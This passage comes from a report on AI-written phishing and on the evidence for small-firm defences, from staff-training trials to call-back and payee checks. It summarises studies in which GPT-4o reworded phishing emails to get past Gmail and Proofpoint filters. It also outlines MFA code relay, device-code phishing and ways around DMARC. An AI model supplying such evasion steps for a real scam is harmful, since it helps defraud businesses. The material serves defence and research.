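The company experiment measured one of these steps. About half of the people who reached the fake login page from the AI-written email entered their login details (59 of 125 at the financial company and 243 of 499 at the multinational). Whether a thief could then have used those details depends on the firm's login protection, which the researchers didn't test.

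Click rates are even less informative about business email compromise, where the message may contain no link. An LLM that writes emails that get people to click a link may be no better than a person at keeping up a convincing exchange about an overdue bill, and click rates don't measure that ability.

By a rough calculation for a firm of eight people, personalising phishing emails with an LLM would more than double the risk of a loss, but a loss from a single round of emails would still be unlikely. If everyone gets a generic phishing email and has a 3.9% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one person clicks is 27% (1 − 0.961⁸). With LLM-personalised emails and a 10% click rate, it is 57%. If 2.35% of clicks led to a theft, as in the profit model, the chance of a loss would rise from about 0.7% to 1.9%.

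The 2.35% comes from online shopping and could be badly wrong for fraud. The eight people also don't act independently, because they talk to one another. At the hospitality company, which had no security team, the researchers sent only 60 emails, and 11 employees asked the managers responsible for IT whether the emails were genuine. In a small office, one such question could warn everyone else before the bookkeeper opens the message, or it could come after the bookkeeper has clicked.

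## Trials of staff training against phishing

Training is supposed to teach staff to ask before they click, and advisers recommend it to small firms more often than any other defence. It usually combines a yearly course of scam videos and a quiz with simulated phishing emails that the employer sends between courses. Anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining what they missed, a method researchers call embedded training.

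To test phishing training, researchers randomly assign some staff to receive it and others to a control group that doesn't. They send both groups the same simulated phishing emails and compare click rates. Random assignment should make the groups alike in caution, workload and computer skills, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the training.

### Three large trials

Lain and colleagues ran the earliest of the three trials, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), at a Swiss company with more than 56,000 employees. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 staff. Half of them saw a training page, which they could read or close, whenever they fell for one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times, so the training appeared to increase clicking. In a questionnaire after the experiment,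 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Lain and colleagues suggest that a false sense of security may explain the extra clicks, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, over eight monthly phishing drills in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only a "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the four other groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked on. On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups.

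The wording of the email affected how many staff were fooled far more than the training did. A fake Outlook password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least one phishing link.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial at an American financial technology firm. Of 12,511 employees, 6,023 got a video lecture with a quiz, 6,026 got the same lecture plus interactive exercises, and 462 got no training until the experiment ended. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% among untrained staff.

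| Trial | Emails per person | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 8 over 15 months | 5.2% | 6.1% | 0.9 points worse |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 over 8 months | 13.8% | 12.0% | 1.7 points better |
| Rozema and Davis | 1, within 3 months of training | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.7 points worse |

The percentages in the first row are the published clicks divided by the emails sent, and those in the second row are plain averages over the ten emails, so the last column differs slightly from the rounded rates.

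The fintech result is the least certain, despite the large total, because the control group was small. The 0.7-point difference has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. Training could have cut the click rate by about two points, which is more than the gain at the hospitals, or raised it by more than three. This trial alone therefore cannot establish the title's claim that training does not work.

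The trials mostly measure what extra training adds for people who have already had some, since no control group was made up of complete beginners. The hospital staff all had to take an annual security course, the Swiss company was already running phishing drills, and the fintech firm requires most employees to train yearly.

The annual course at the hospitals doesn't seem to have helped much either. Staff became due for it at different times of year, depending mainly on when they had joined, so Ho and colleagues could compare employees who had taken it recently with those who were overdue. Employees who had taken the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison wasn't randomized, but if the course protected people for even a few months, the recently trained group would probably have clicked less.

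### Percentage points and percent

In the hospital trial, the control group clicked on about 138 of every 1,000 simulated phishing emails and the trained groups on about 120. Training therefore lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about 12 percent relative to the control group's rate, and the effect can sound small or large depending on which figure is quoted. When Ho and colleagues describe a reduction "of only 2%" in their introduction, they mean percentage points.

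They also give a third figure, from a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each email and how often each person had clicked before. Trained staff had 9.5% lower odds of clicking (clicks divided by non-clicks), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% to 13.7%. The interval excludes zero, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small even at the upper end.

For a firm of eight people who act independently, the plain averages imply that the chance of at least one clicking on a given email falls from about 70% to 64%.

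### Why security firms report much larger falls

KnowBe4 reports an improvement many times larger from the training it sells. In its 2026 data, which cover 14.8 million users, 33.2% of employees clicked before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. The company's web page for its *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives the fall as 87%, which is the change from 33.2% to 4.2%. The headline of the press release from KnowBe4 (2026) gives it as 79%, which matches the change from 20.1% to 4.2%.

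The more serious problem is the lack of an untrained group for comparison. KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) compares results from one simulated phishing test before training, another within 90 days and another after a year or more. This method counts the effects of anything else that changed between tests, including the emails, as effects of training. At the hospitals, a drill that began with the vacation notice and ended with the Outlook notice would have shown a 94% fall in clicks without any training.

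The group being measured can also change. Unless the training company follows the same firms throughout, firms that cancel after six months count towards the starting click rate but not the one-year rate. The firms that stay may be the ones that take security seriously. Employees may also learn to recognise their employer's drills, which lowers the click rate on drills without necessarily protecting anyone from a criminal's email.

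KnowBe4 reports that among its customers with fewer than 250 employees, 24.6% of staff clicked at the start. After 90 days the rate was still above 20% in 14 of 19 industries, but after a year it was below 5% in all of them. KnowBe4 concludes that firms should train staff continuously rather than run one-off campaigns. That may be right, but the late drop could also come from easier emails or from less committed customers leaving, and only a control group could separate these explanations.

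### Interactive and repeated training

A fair objection to these trials is that they tested poor training, or training that people ignored. At the hospitals, more than half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of sessions. Among people assigned to the interactive pages, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who hadn't.

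Completing the training was a choice, however, so the people who did it may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the result, because staff who completed the static pages did no better than those who skipped them. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish than a static page, so finishing one may select more strongly for careful people. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to training they can't leave.

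CREST (2026), a British research centre on security threats, advises caution about punishment and about compulsory training after an employee clicks a phishing link, because both harm employees' wellbeing. It recommends a "lean" version of the training page instead.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing drills sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one drill, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but the combination of clicking and seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of clicking again, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

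Pages that appealed to emotion, or that urged staff to report suspicious mail, largely removed this effect. Pages showing the email with its warning signs marked made it slightly worse. The university didn't assign the pages at random, so these estimates are weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

Part of the benefit of training may come from the reminder that phishing exists, and a small firm can send reminders for free. In a later Swiss experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training produced small improvements, but according to Ho and colleagues, the training did no better than emails that only warned of consequences for failing future drills.

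### What click rates miss

An employee who reports a suspicious email can protect everyone who hasn't opened it yet, a benefit that click rates don't measure. Staff at the Swiss company could report emails with a button. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and reported more when they were told they had been right. Over the last five months, their reports led to the discovery of 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns.

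Reports still come too late to help the fastest clickers. KnowBe4 cites a Verizon finding that the median click on a malicious link comes 21 seconds after the person starts dealing with the email, while the median report at the fintech firm took 21 minutes. Even so, of the 17 simulated emails at the firm that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked.

This evidence doesn't show that training increases reporting. At the fintech firm, 9.7% of trained staff and 8.9% of the control group reported the email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Making reporting easy and thanking staff who report may matter more than another course.

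A small firm has fewer people who might report a phishing email. If each person has a 9.6% chance of reporting an email, which was the average at the fintech firm, the chance that at least one of eight people reports it is about 55%. The same few people also tend to do the reporting. In the university data, 43% of those who had reported one simulated email reported the next, compared with 4% of the others. But an employee in a small office can warn everyone by speaking up, without a reporting button or a security team.

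### Trials in small and medium-sized firms

Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to very small organisations, and the other two trials also took place at employers with more than 12,000 staff. The best evidence for smaller firms is a Dutch trial with 667 firms and 33,016 employees, described in the OECD's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs*. The trial ran from May to October 2021, according to *1 in 5 employees fall for phishing email* (2022), a press release from the Digital Trust Center, the Dutch government body that requested it.

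The organisers randomly divided the firms into four groups and sent every employee two simulated phishing emails. They varied the interval between the two, so some people received a given email after an earlier drill and others received it as their first. Anyone who clicked saw a page on how to recognise phishing.

In the first drill, 22% of employees clicked. About a month later, 9.9% of people who had already had a drill clicked, compared with 19.8% of people who hadn't. After two and a half or three and a half months, the two groups did not differ significantly.

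The Dutch firms' ten-point gain is about six times the gain at the hospitals. One reason may be that the Dutch comparison group had not yet received a drill, while the hospitals' control group received every drill but not the lesson. The Dutch figure therefore includes the effect of being reminded that fake emails exist. The Dutch staff may also have had less training beforehand, and so more to learn.

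The result is less certain than the total of 33,016 employees suggests, because the organisers assigned whole firms to groups, about 167 firms in each, and colleagues influence one another. *Falling and failing (to learn)* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper on the trial, reports only a "non-systematic, short-term effect", whereas the OECD page says that clicks halved. The firms averaged about 50 employees, so many would count as medium-sized in Europe, and the result could differ for a six-person business.

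The Digital Trust Center (2022) describes a second Dutch project, which tested phishing reporting in 13 metalworking firms with 10 to 85 employees who used email. Some firms got a reporting button, posters, monitor stickers and a guide for managers, some got only an internal reporting point, and the rest got nothing.

The OECD's *Reporting fake emails* gives results for four firms with 160 employees in total. The share of employees reporting a simulated email rose from almost 3% to nearly 30% within two weeks, but had fallen to 18% after six or seven weeks. Clicks fell from 18% to about 3%. The OECD gives only before-and-after figures, so the fall in clicks could partly reflect a less convincing email, though the tenfold rise in reporting is harder to explain that way.

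Australia tried to reach far more firms with Cyber Wardens, a programme that trains someone inside each small business to watch for threats. The Australian Treasury (2026) lists a grant of up to A$22.995 million over three years. According to SamSearch's *Australian Government Concludes Funding for Cyber Wardens Program*, more than 20,000 people completed the training, against an original goal of 50,000 to 60,000, and the government is ending the programme's funding. The number of graduates doesn't measure whether their firms lose less money to scams.

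Advisers can also reach small firms without training staff. Klaver, van 't Hoff-de Goede and colleagues (2026), in *Van kwetsbaarheid naar weerbaarheid*, scanned the public-facing systems of 2,646 small and medium-sized Dutch firms for weaknesses and posted each owner a report with advice. Two months later, the risk scores of the 2,056 firms in the test group had fallen significantly more than those of the 590 in the comparison group. The effect was small and came mostly from easy fixes, such as settings that stop others from misusing the firm's email address. In the first phase, some owners mistook the letter for a scam.

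A small firm can't tell from its own drills whether training works. If each of eight employees always has a 14% chance of clicking, about three drills in ten will produce no clicks, so a fall from two clicks in January to none in June is very weak evidence that training worked. Researchers using a single test email would need more than 5,000 people in each group to detect an improvement as small as the one at the hospitals. Drills can still show whether employees know whom to tell about a suspicious email.

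### Looking for signs of AI in text

Older training taught staff to look for spelling mistakes and clumsy English. Some newer advice is to look for signs that AI wrote an email, such as stilted or overly polished wording. These sets of signs nearly contradict each other, and a scammer can avoid both by asking a chatbot for a short, casual message.

At the fintech firm, the researchers used a NIST scale to rate each email's difficulty based on its visible flaws and how well it fit the recipient's work. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain useful, because generative AI can produce convincing emails without the usual flaws.

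In an experiment in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated phishing emails that an LLM had written from public social media data as realistic and not very suspicious. A separate group rated phishing emails from an APWG collection as more suspicious. The AI-written emails aroused less suspicion when they fitted the recipient better and came from a more credible sender. Personal detail may therefore matter more than wording. Staff who have learned to trust a message because it mentions a real project would be easier to fool.

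People also make many mistakes when they know they are looking for phishing. Participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) recognised 74.7% of synthetic phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of legitimate ones. Nearly half of the test emails were phishing, a far higher share than in an ordinary inbox. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 emails were phishing and its staff did as well as the participants, they would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 110 legitimate emails.

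Both experiments tested whether people can recognise a scam, which is a different skill from recognising AI-written text. Recognising AI-written text would also be little help in sorting mail, since honest senders use chatbots too.

Employees can judge an email better by what it asks for than by its style. A request to change bank details, buy gift cards or enter a password deserves a check however good the English is, and employees can learn that rule quickly.

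## Field evidence on login protection, email filters and payment checks

Staff training depends on someone noticing the scam, but other defences can work even when nobody does. A filter may remove the email before anyone reads it, a second login step can make a stolen password useless, and a phone call before a payment can expose a fraudulent request that staff believed. The table lists these defences in the order they apply during a scam.

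| Step of the scam | Defence | Evidence | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email arrives | Spam and phishing filter | Tested in trials (laboratory only) | Usually included with email |
| An email arrives | DMARC sender check | Reasoning alone | Free, but needs careful set-up |
| A thief uses a stolen password | Multi-factor authentication | Field data | Usually free; a few seconds per login |
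| A thief uses a stolen password | Passkeys | Reasoning alone | Usually free on recent devices |
| The firm is about to pay | Call-back check | Reasoning alone | A few minutes per change of bank details |
| The firm is about to pay | Payee-name matching | Field data, weak | Free in the EU |
| The firm is about to pay | Two-person approval | Reasoning alone | A second person's time |
| The money has gone | Recall and reimbursement | Field data | A phone call and a claim |
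| Several steps | Cyber Essentials certificate | Field data, weak | An annual fee |

None of this evidence comes from randomized trials, unlike some of the evidence on staff training. The label "reasoning alone" describes the state of the research on a defence, and a defence with that label can still be one of the best, as the call-back check probably is.

### Whether reworded scams get past filters

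A filter scores each email on its wording, links and header (the technical record of where the email came from). Scammers can easily change the wording with an LLM, and Hao and colleagues inferred from real spam that this is one of the main ways they use LLMs.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested whether SpamAssassin, a free filter, could still catch spam after an LLM reworded it. They used GPT-3.5 to make spam that SpamAssassin had caught sound less aggressive, then sent it through the filter again. SpamAssassin passed up to 73.7% of the reworded emails as legitimate.

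That figure is 101 of 137 emails, and the researchers had removed most of the header from each one. With the original headers, the filter passed 107 of 1,135 emails, or 9.4%, which is the more realistic result because real mail arrives with its headers. Without the headers, even emails with their original wording got past SpamAssassin 91% of the time. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and the filter ran on its default settings.

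The LLM's rewording got 9.4% of the emails through, while swapping suspicious words for milder ones from a list got only 0.4% through.

Later in 2024, Afane, Wei and colleagues tested Gmail's and Proofpoint's commercial filters, along with SpamAssassin, in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They told GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails to remove urgency, greet the recipient by name and keep the original request. In a second version, they also gave it three examples written to get past filters. The table shows how many of 600 phishing emails each filter missed.

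| Filter | Original emails | Reworded on instructions | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |

If a firm's email filter performed as in the Gmail row, about two of every 100 phishing emails would reach its staff with their original wording, and about 20 would if carefully reworded.

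The experiment may overstate the danger. When a criminal sends the same scam to thousands of firms, the filter can use signals besides wording, such as a server that only just began sending email or a link that other users have reported. A few hundred test emails provide fewer of these signals. The results are also two years old, and both filters and LLMs have changed since.

Filters can also learn from reworded emails. When Afane and colleagues trained three simple detection programs on LLM-written phishing, the programs' accuracy on reworded emails rose by 10 to 13 percent. Most small firms get such updates automatically from their email provider. Owners mainly need to leave the filter on, though it does not stop scam phone calls.

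### What DMARC stops

A sender can type any address into the "From" line of an email. DMARC is a setting that lets the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @) help other people's mail systems reject such forgeries. It builds on two older checks. One checks whether the sending server is on the owner's published list of servers allowed to send mail for the domain. The other checks a digital signature that the owner's server adds to each message. An email passes DMARC only if at least one of these checks succeeds for the domain in the "From" line.

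The owner also publishes an instruction on whether to deliver mail that fails, put it in the spam folder or reject it. Many firms begin with the first option, which produces reports but doesn't stop forgeries.

Even then, a scammer has several ways round DMARC:

- registering a similar domain, such as one with an extra letter, and setting up DMARC correctly for it;
- writing from a free webmail account with the boss's name as the display name;
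- sending the email from the supplier's real mailbox after stealing the password.

DMARC therefore mainly protects a firm's customers and suppliers from mail forged in the firm's name. It also helps protect the firm's own inbox when the domains it deals with have strict DMARC settings and its email provider applies them.

The case for DMARC is based on how it works, not on a measured fall in fraud. In the Dutch project that posted security reports to small firms, some owners fixed settings of this kind, but the researchers didn't measure losses. A DMARC record is free to publish. The main risk is that a strict setting blocks the firm's own invoices or newsletters when they are sent through an outside service that nobody has authorised, so it makes sense to read the DMARC reports for a few weeks before using one.

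### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) limits what a thief can do with a stolen password, usually by also asking for a code from a phone.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much multifactor authentication (MFA) reduced break-ins to Microsoft's business accounts between April and September 2022. Specialists checked a sample of accounts with suspicious activity for break-ins, and the researchers scaled up the results to all accounts. They estimated that intruders had got into 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of those with it, a rate 99.2% lower. For a firm of eight people at average risk, the chance of at least one account being broken into during those five months would have been about 8% without MFA and 0.06% with it.

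A firm that turns on MFA probably also closes old accounts and chooses better passwords, so some of the 99.2% may come from those habits. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes one of the code apps.

A second part of the study largely avoids the problem of careful firms. Meyer and colleagues looked at accounts whose passwords had leaked, and found 7,861 with MFA where an attacker had tried to log in with the correct password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and codes from Microsoft's app in 0.99%. The researchers describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, but that figure compares failure rates, and both methods stopped more than 98% of the attacks.

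Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which login challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. AI makes it easier to tailor phishing to a small firm, so the 76% figure may be the most relevant here.

Newer MFA figures would be valuable because phishing methods have changed since 2022. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025), a paper on decoy passwords that raise an alarm when a thief uses one, still cites the Microsoft study for its MFA figures.

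Most business email services include MFA at no extra charge. The main drawback is inconvenience, especially when someone loses a phone, so each person needs a backup method. A firm that can't add MFA to every account at once should start with email, because a thief who controls a mailbox can often reset the passwords to other services.

### Relayed codes and passkeys

An attacker can get past a one-time code by making the victim hand it over. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* notes that phishing and session hijacking can both defeat MFA. A typical attack combines the two:

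1. The victim clicks a link to a fake login page, which passes everything they type to the real site.
2. The real site accepts the password and asks for a code.
3. The victim types the code into the fake page, and the attacker's software sends it on within seconds.
4. The real site logs the attacker in and issues a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in.

The attacker can then use the cookie without another code. The same trick works by phone. One caller persuaded Kenny Sumner, a heating technician, to read out six digits.

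A passkey replaces the code with a secret key that the employee's device creates and links to the site's web address. At each login the real site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key. A fake site has a different address, so the device finds no matching key and signs nothing. The employee never sees the key, so they can't type it or read it out. An LLM can write a more convincing invitation to the fake page, but that won't make the device sign.

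Passkeys don't stop every attack. If the site also accepts a password and a texted code, an attacker can ask for those instead. Malware on the employee's computer can steal the session cookie after a genuine login. Passkeys also don't stop device code phishing, because the victim approves the attacker's device on the real login page. The espionage group that Anthropic caught using Claude used this technique. A firm that doesn't need device codes can ask whoever manages its email to switch them off.

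There is no good published figure for how many small firms have avoided fraud by using passkeys, but the reason passkeys resist relay attacks is clear enough to justify preferring them wherever a service offers them.

### Calling back

A call-back check is a rule that nobody changes a supplier's bank details or makes an unusual payment until they have confirmed the request by calling a phone number already on file. The employee doesn't have to judge whether an email, invoice or voice is genuine, because the real supplier or boss will say if the request is false. The check therefore works no matter how convincing the fake is.

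A simple example shows how this changes the effect of AI. Suppose a clumsy fake fools half of employees and a perfect one fools all of them. If the firm makes a verification call for 19 of every 20 requests, the clumsy fake succeeds once in 40 attempts and the perfect one once in 20. In this example, better fakes double the losses, while abandoning the calls would multiply them by 20.

In the model, the fake doesn't affect whether someone makes the call, but scammers work hard to prevent that call. The fake lawyer in the alleged $129 million scheme had lines to keep employees from talking to colleagues. A claim that the matter is secret or too urgent for a call should be a reason to make one, and owners have to accept being called back when a request comes from them.

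A callback check fails if the phone number comes from the suspicious email or the new invoice. A scammer may also ask the firm to update a supplier's phone number months before asking it to change the bank details, so a new phone number also needs to be confirmed by calling the old one. An incoming call never counts as confirmation, even if the voice or number is familiar.

There are no trials of payment checks, only supporting cases. In the Arup fraud, for example, a question to headquarters exposed the scam, but too late to stop the transfers. Many firms rarely change their bank details, so checking each change may take a small firm an hour or two a year.

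### Matching the payee's name

Banks traditionally sent a transfer to whatever account number the customer entered, without checking that the name matched. A fraudster could send a fake invoice with a supplier's name and the fraudster's account number, and the payment would go through.

In a name check, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account number before sending the money. Britain calls this Confirmation of Payee, and its major banks had to offer it from June 2020. Euro area banks have had to provide the equivalent, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer sees one of four results: match, close match (with the name on the account shown), no match, or verification not possible.

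Promoters of payee-name checks often cite an 81% fall in fraud in the Netherlands, but they disagree about which fraud fell. *What is Confirmation of Payee?*, a web page by the payments consultancy RedCompass Labs, applies the figure to invoice fraud. Finextra's *What Australia's Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* applies it to impersonation fraud, Bish and Nounou's *Confirmation of Payee* (2024) to fraud in "foreign domestic transfers", and RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* to all fraud. These can't all be right, and none of the four explains how the fall was measured, so the figure is not good evidence that small firms would see 81% less fraud of any kind.

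The British figures are also hard to interpret. Finextra quotes falls since 2020 of 32% in invoice scams, 30% in investment scams and 30% in impersonation scams. A name check should work best against invoice scams, where victims know whom they mean to pay. In an investment scam, victims often believe in the fraudster's company and expect to see its name. Such similar falls suggest that something other than the name check caused much of the decline. Losses rose in the short run. Cox (2022), in *Has Confirmation of Payee Reduced APP Fraud?*, reports that Britons lost more than £580 million in 2021 to scams in which the victim makes the transfer, 40% more than the year before.

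In France, fraud by manipulation, which includes fake bank advisers, fake chief executives and swapped account numbers, rose from €384 million in 2024 to €516 million in 2025, according to *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (Beau and Lasalle, 2026). The name check covered less than three months of 2025, so the rise doesn't show that it failed. The 2026 figures will be a better test of whether it works.

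Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, asked people about the payment-checking service it runs. In its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That is about a third of all Latvians, far more than fraudsters are likely to have targeted in five months, so most of the incorrect transfers were presumably typing errors.

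Frequent false alarms could weaken the check, because people who see many warnings learn to click past them. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that about 80% of the 180 million checks in its first month in France gave a full or partial match, so some 36 million did not. Figures in OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from France's payment-security observatory, imply about one fraudulent transfer in 22,000. If a fifth of all transfers failed to match, more than 4,000 legitimate transfers would fail the check for each fraudulent one.

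Many mismatches have ordinary causes. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists trading names that differ from the legal name, truncated names, and accounts that one company uses to collect money for another. A small firm can avoid most of these mismatches by asking each supplier for the exact name on its account when first setting up payment, which makes any later mismatch a stronger warning sign.

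Scammers can also open an account in a similar name, or explain a name mismatch in advance, for example by saying that a finance company now collects payment on their invoices. EU rules let businesses opt out of the name check when they submit payments in bulk, but a firm that pays its suppliers from a file is safer keeping it.

American firms have less protection. The Federal Reserve introduced a name-checking service for banks in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification* says the service initially uses 12 months of past payments, so a thief's new account may have no history to compare. Owners have to ask whether their bank uses it.

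### A second person, or a night's wait

Many banks let a firm require two people to approve a transfer. This makes it harder for a scammer to isolate one employee and also guards against dishonest staff.

If two approvers each miss half of all fraudulent requests and judge independently, only a quarter will get past both. But the second approver often sees the same fake email and assumes the first has checked it, so the share may stay close to half. Requiring two approvals works better if the second person has to ask who made the call-back, when, and to which number.

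In a firm of two people, a second person can approve payments unless one of them is on holiday. Someone who works alone may find an outside bookkeeper who agrees to do this. Otherwise, the owner can wait until the next morning before making a first payment to any new account, and set a low daily transfer limit at the bank. Both rules leave time for doubts without requiring the owner to recognize a fake.

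Some field evidence supports delaying payments, although it concerns cheques. Beau and Lasalle report that French banks stopped €158 million of fraud by holding back suspicious cheque deposits.

### Getting the money back

A bank can recall a transfer only while it can still reach the money. Thieves usually move it through a chain of other people's accounts (mule accounts), which takes only minutes with instant payments. In France, fraudsters took about €41 of every €100,000 sent by instant transfer in 2025, compared with about €6 for online-banking transfers, according to OSMP. Paying a new supplier by ordinary transfer instead of instant transfer gives a firm a little more time to change its mind.

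A firm that discovers a fraud should first phone its bank, using the number on its card or statement, and ask it to contact the receiving bank. The firm should also file a police report the same day or, in the United States, a complaint with the FBI.

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have also had to repay eligible victims who were tricked into authorising a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme covers individuals, some charities and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so a firm of 12 people is not covered.

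Victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams recovered 65% of the money they lost, up from 54% before the reimbursement scheme, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* gives 88%, but that figure counts only losses the scheme covers, which exclude international payments, among others. The 65% is a share of all APP scam losses. Plenitude also reports that banks closed 82% of claims within five business days.

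Frontier Economics found that the value of scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The evaluators think the scheme was a major cause, partly because fraud fell most at the banks that previously had the most. But unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and the evaluators had no comparison group because the rules changed for every bank at once. They warn that some fraud may have moved to payments outside the scheme, which would hurt firms with ten or more staff.

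### Cyber Essentials

Small firms that prefer a ready-made list of protections can use Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies firms for having five: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control over who has access, and protection against malicious software (BSI, a standards and certification body, 2024). For the basic certificate, an outside body verifies the firm's self-assessment. The "Plus" version adds independent testing. Firms must renew either certificate each year.

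In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech from October 2024, the minister said "we can now prove" that the Cyber Essentials scheme works, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published the same day, cites 80% fewer claims, from 2022 data on organisations with the same insurance policy.

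Firms choose whether to certify, and careful firms may be more likely to do so. Suppose every certified firm is careful but only a fifth of uncertified firms are, and that 0.2% of careful firms and 2% of careless ones make a claim each year. Certified firms would then make 88% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect.

DSIT's evaluators raise the same objection. Certified organisations told them they would very probably have adopted the five protections anyway, and the evaluators say these organisations may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". But 35% of certified organisations first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. Those firms didn't certify simply because they were careful, so an insurer could learn a lot by comparing their insurance claims with those of similar firms that don't bid for such contracts.

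None of the five protections checks payments, which is a more serious limitation against scams. The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, explains that the scheme was designed with attacks over the internet using publicly known tools in mind. It can make a mailbox harder to break into, but a certified firm can still pay a forged invoice. The certificate costs the smallest firms a few hundred pounds a year. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had one in early 2024, according to The Record, a security news site.

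### New bank details, confirmed by a cloned voice

In an invented example, an eight-person joinery firm owes a timber supplier £18,400. On Tuesday its bookkeeper gets an email that appears to come from the supplier, with "new bank details" for Friday's payment. She replies to ask whether this is right. An hour later a scammer phones her, using a clone of the supplier's owner's voice, which she has known for years. The scammer apologises for the trouble and confirms the new account.

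What the defences can do depends on how the thief sent the email.

| Defence | Forged copy of the supplier's address | Similar-looking address | Supplier's own hacked mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA at the supplier | No effect | No effect | Prevents most break-ins |
| Supplier's DMARC set to "reject" | Stops the email | No effect | No effect |
| Joinery's email filter | May stop it | May stop it | Unlikely to stop it |
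| Call-back to the number on file | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Stops the payment |
| Payee-name match | Warns, unless the account name is similar | Same | Same |

The worst case is a hacked supplier mailbox. The thief's email comes from the right address, continues an earlier conversation and contains no link, so the filter has little to detect. The bookkeeper's reply goes to the thief. Only the supplier could have prevented the hack, by using MFA or, better, a passkey.

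The joinery's first good chance to stop the fraud comes when the scammer phones. Under a call-back rule, the bookkeeper hangs up and dials the number on the supplier's original contract. The real owner knows nothing about a new account, so the payment stops. The bookkeeper doesn't have to decide whether the voice was real, and her call also warns the supplier that someone is reading its mail.

If the bookkeeper skips the call, the joinery's owner may still stop the payment as second approver, provided he asks whether she rang the supplier or someone rang her. If he only looks at the email, he'll probably approve the payment. When she enters the account number, a British or EU bank will check the name. If the account is in a stranger's name, the result will be "no match", which should prompt her to call the supplier. She may ignore that warning if the caller has already told her that the account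 belongs to the supplier's finance company.

If the joinery pays on Friday and the real supplier asks for the money the following Thursday, a recall is unlikely to recover much. If the joinery is in Britain, falls within the microenterprise limits and paid a British account, it can claim the £18,400 from its bank, less an excess of up to £100. The bank may refuse if it decides that the joinery ignored a clear warning, and it could cite a "no match" message as that warning.
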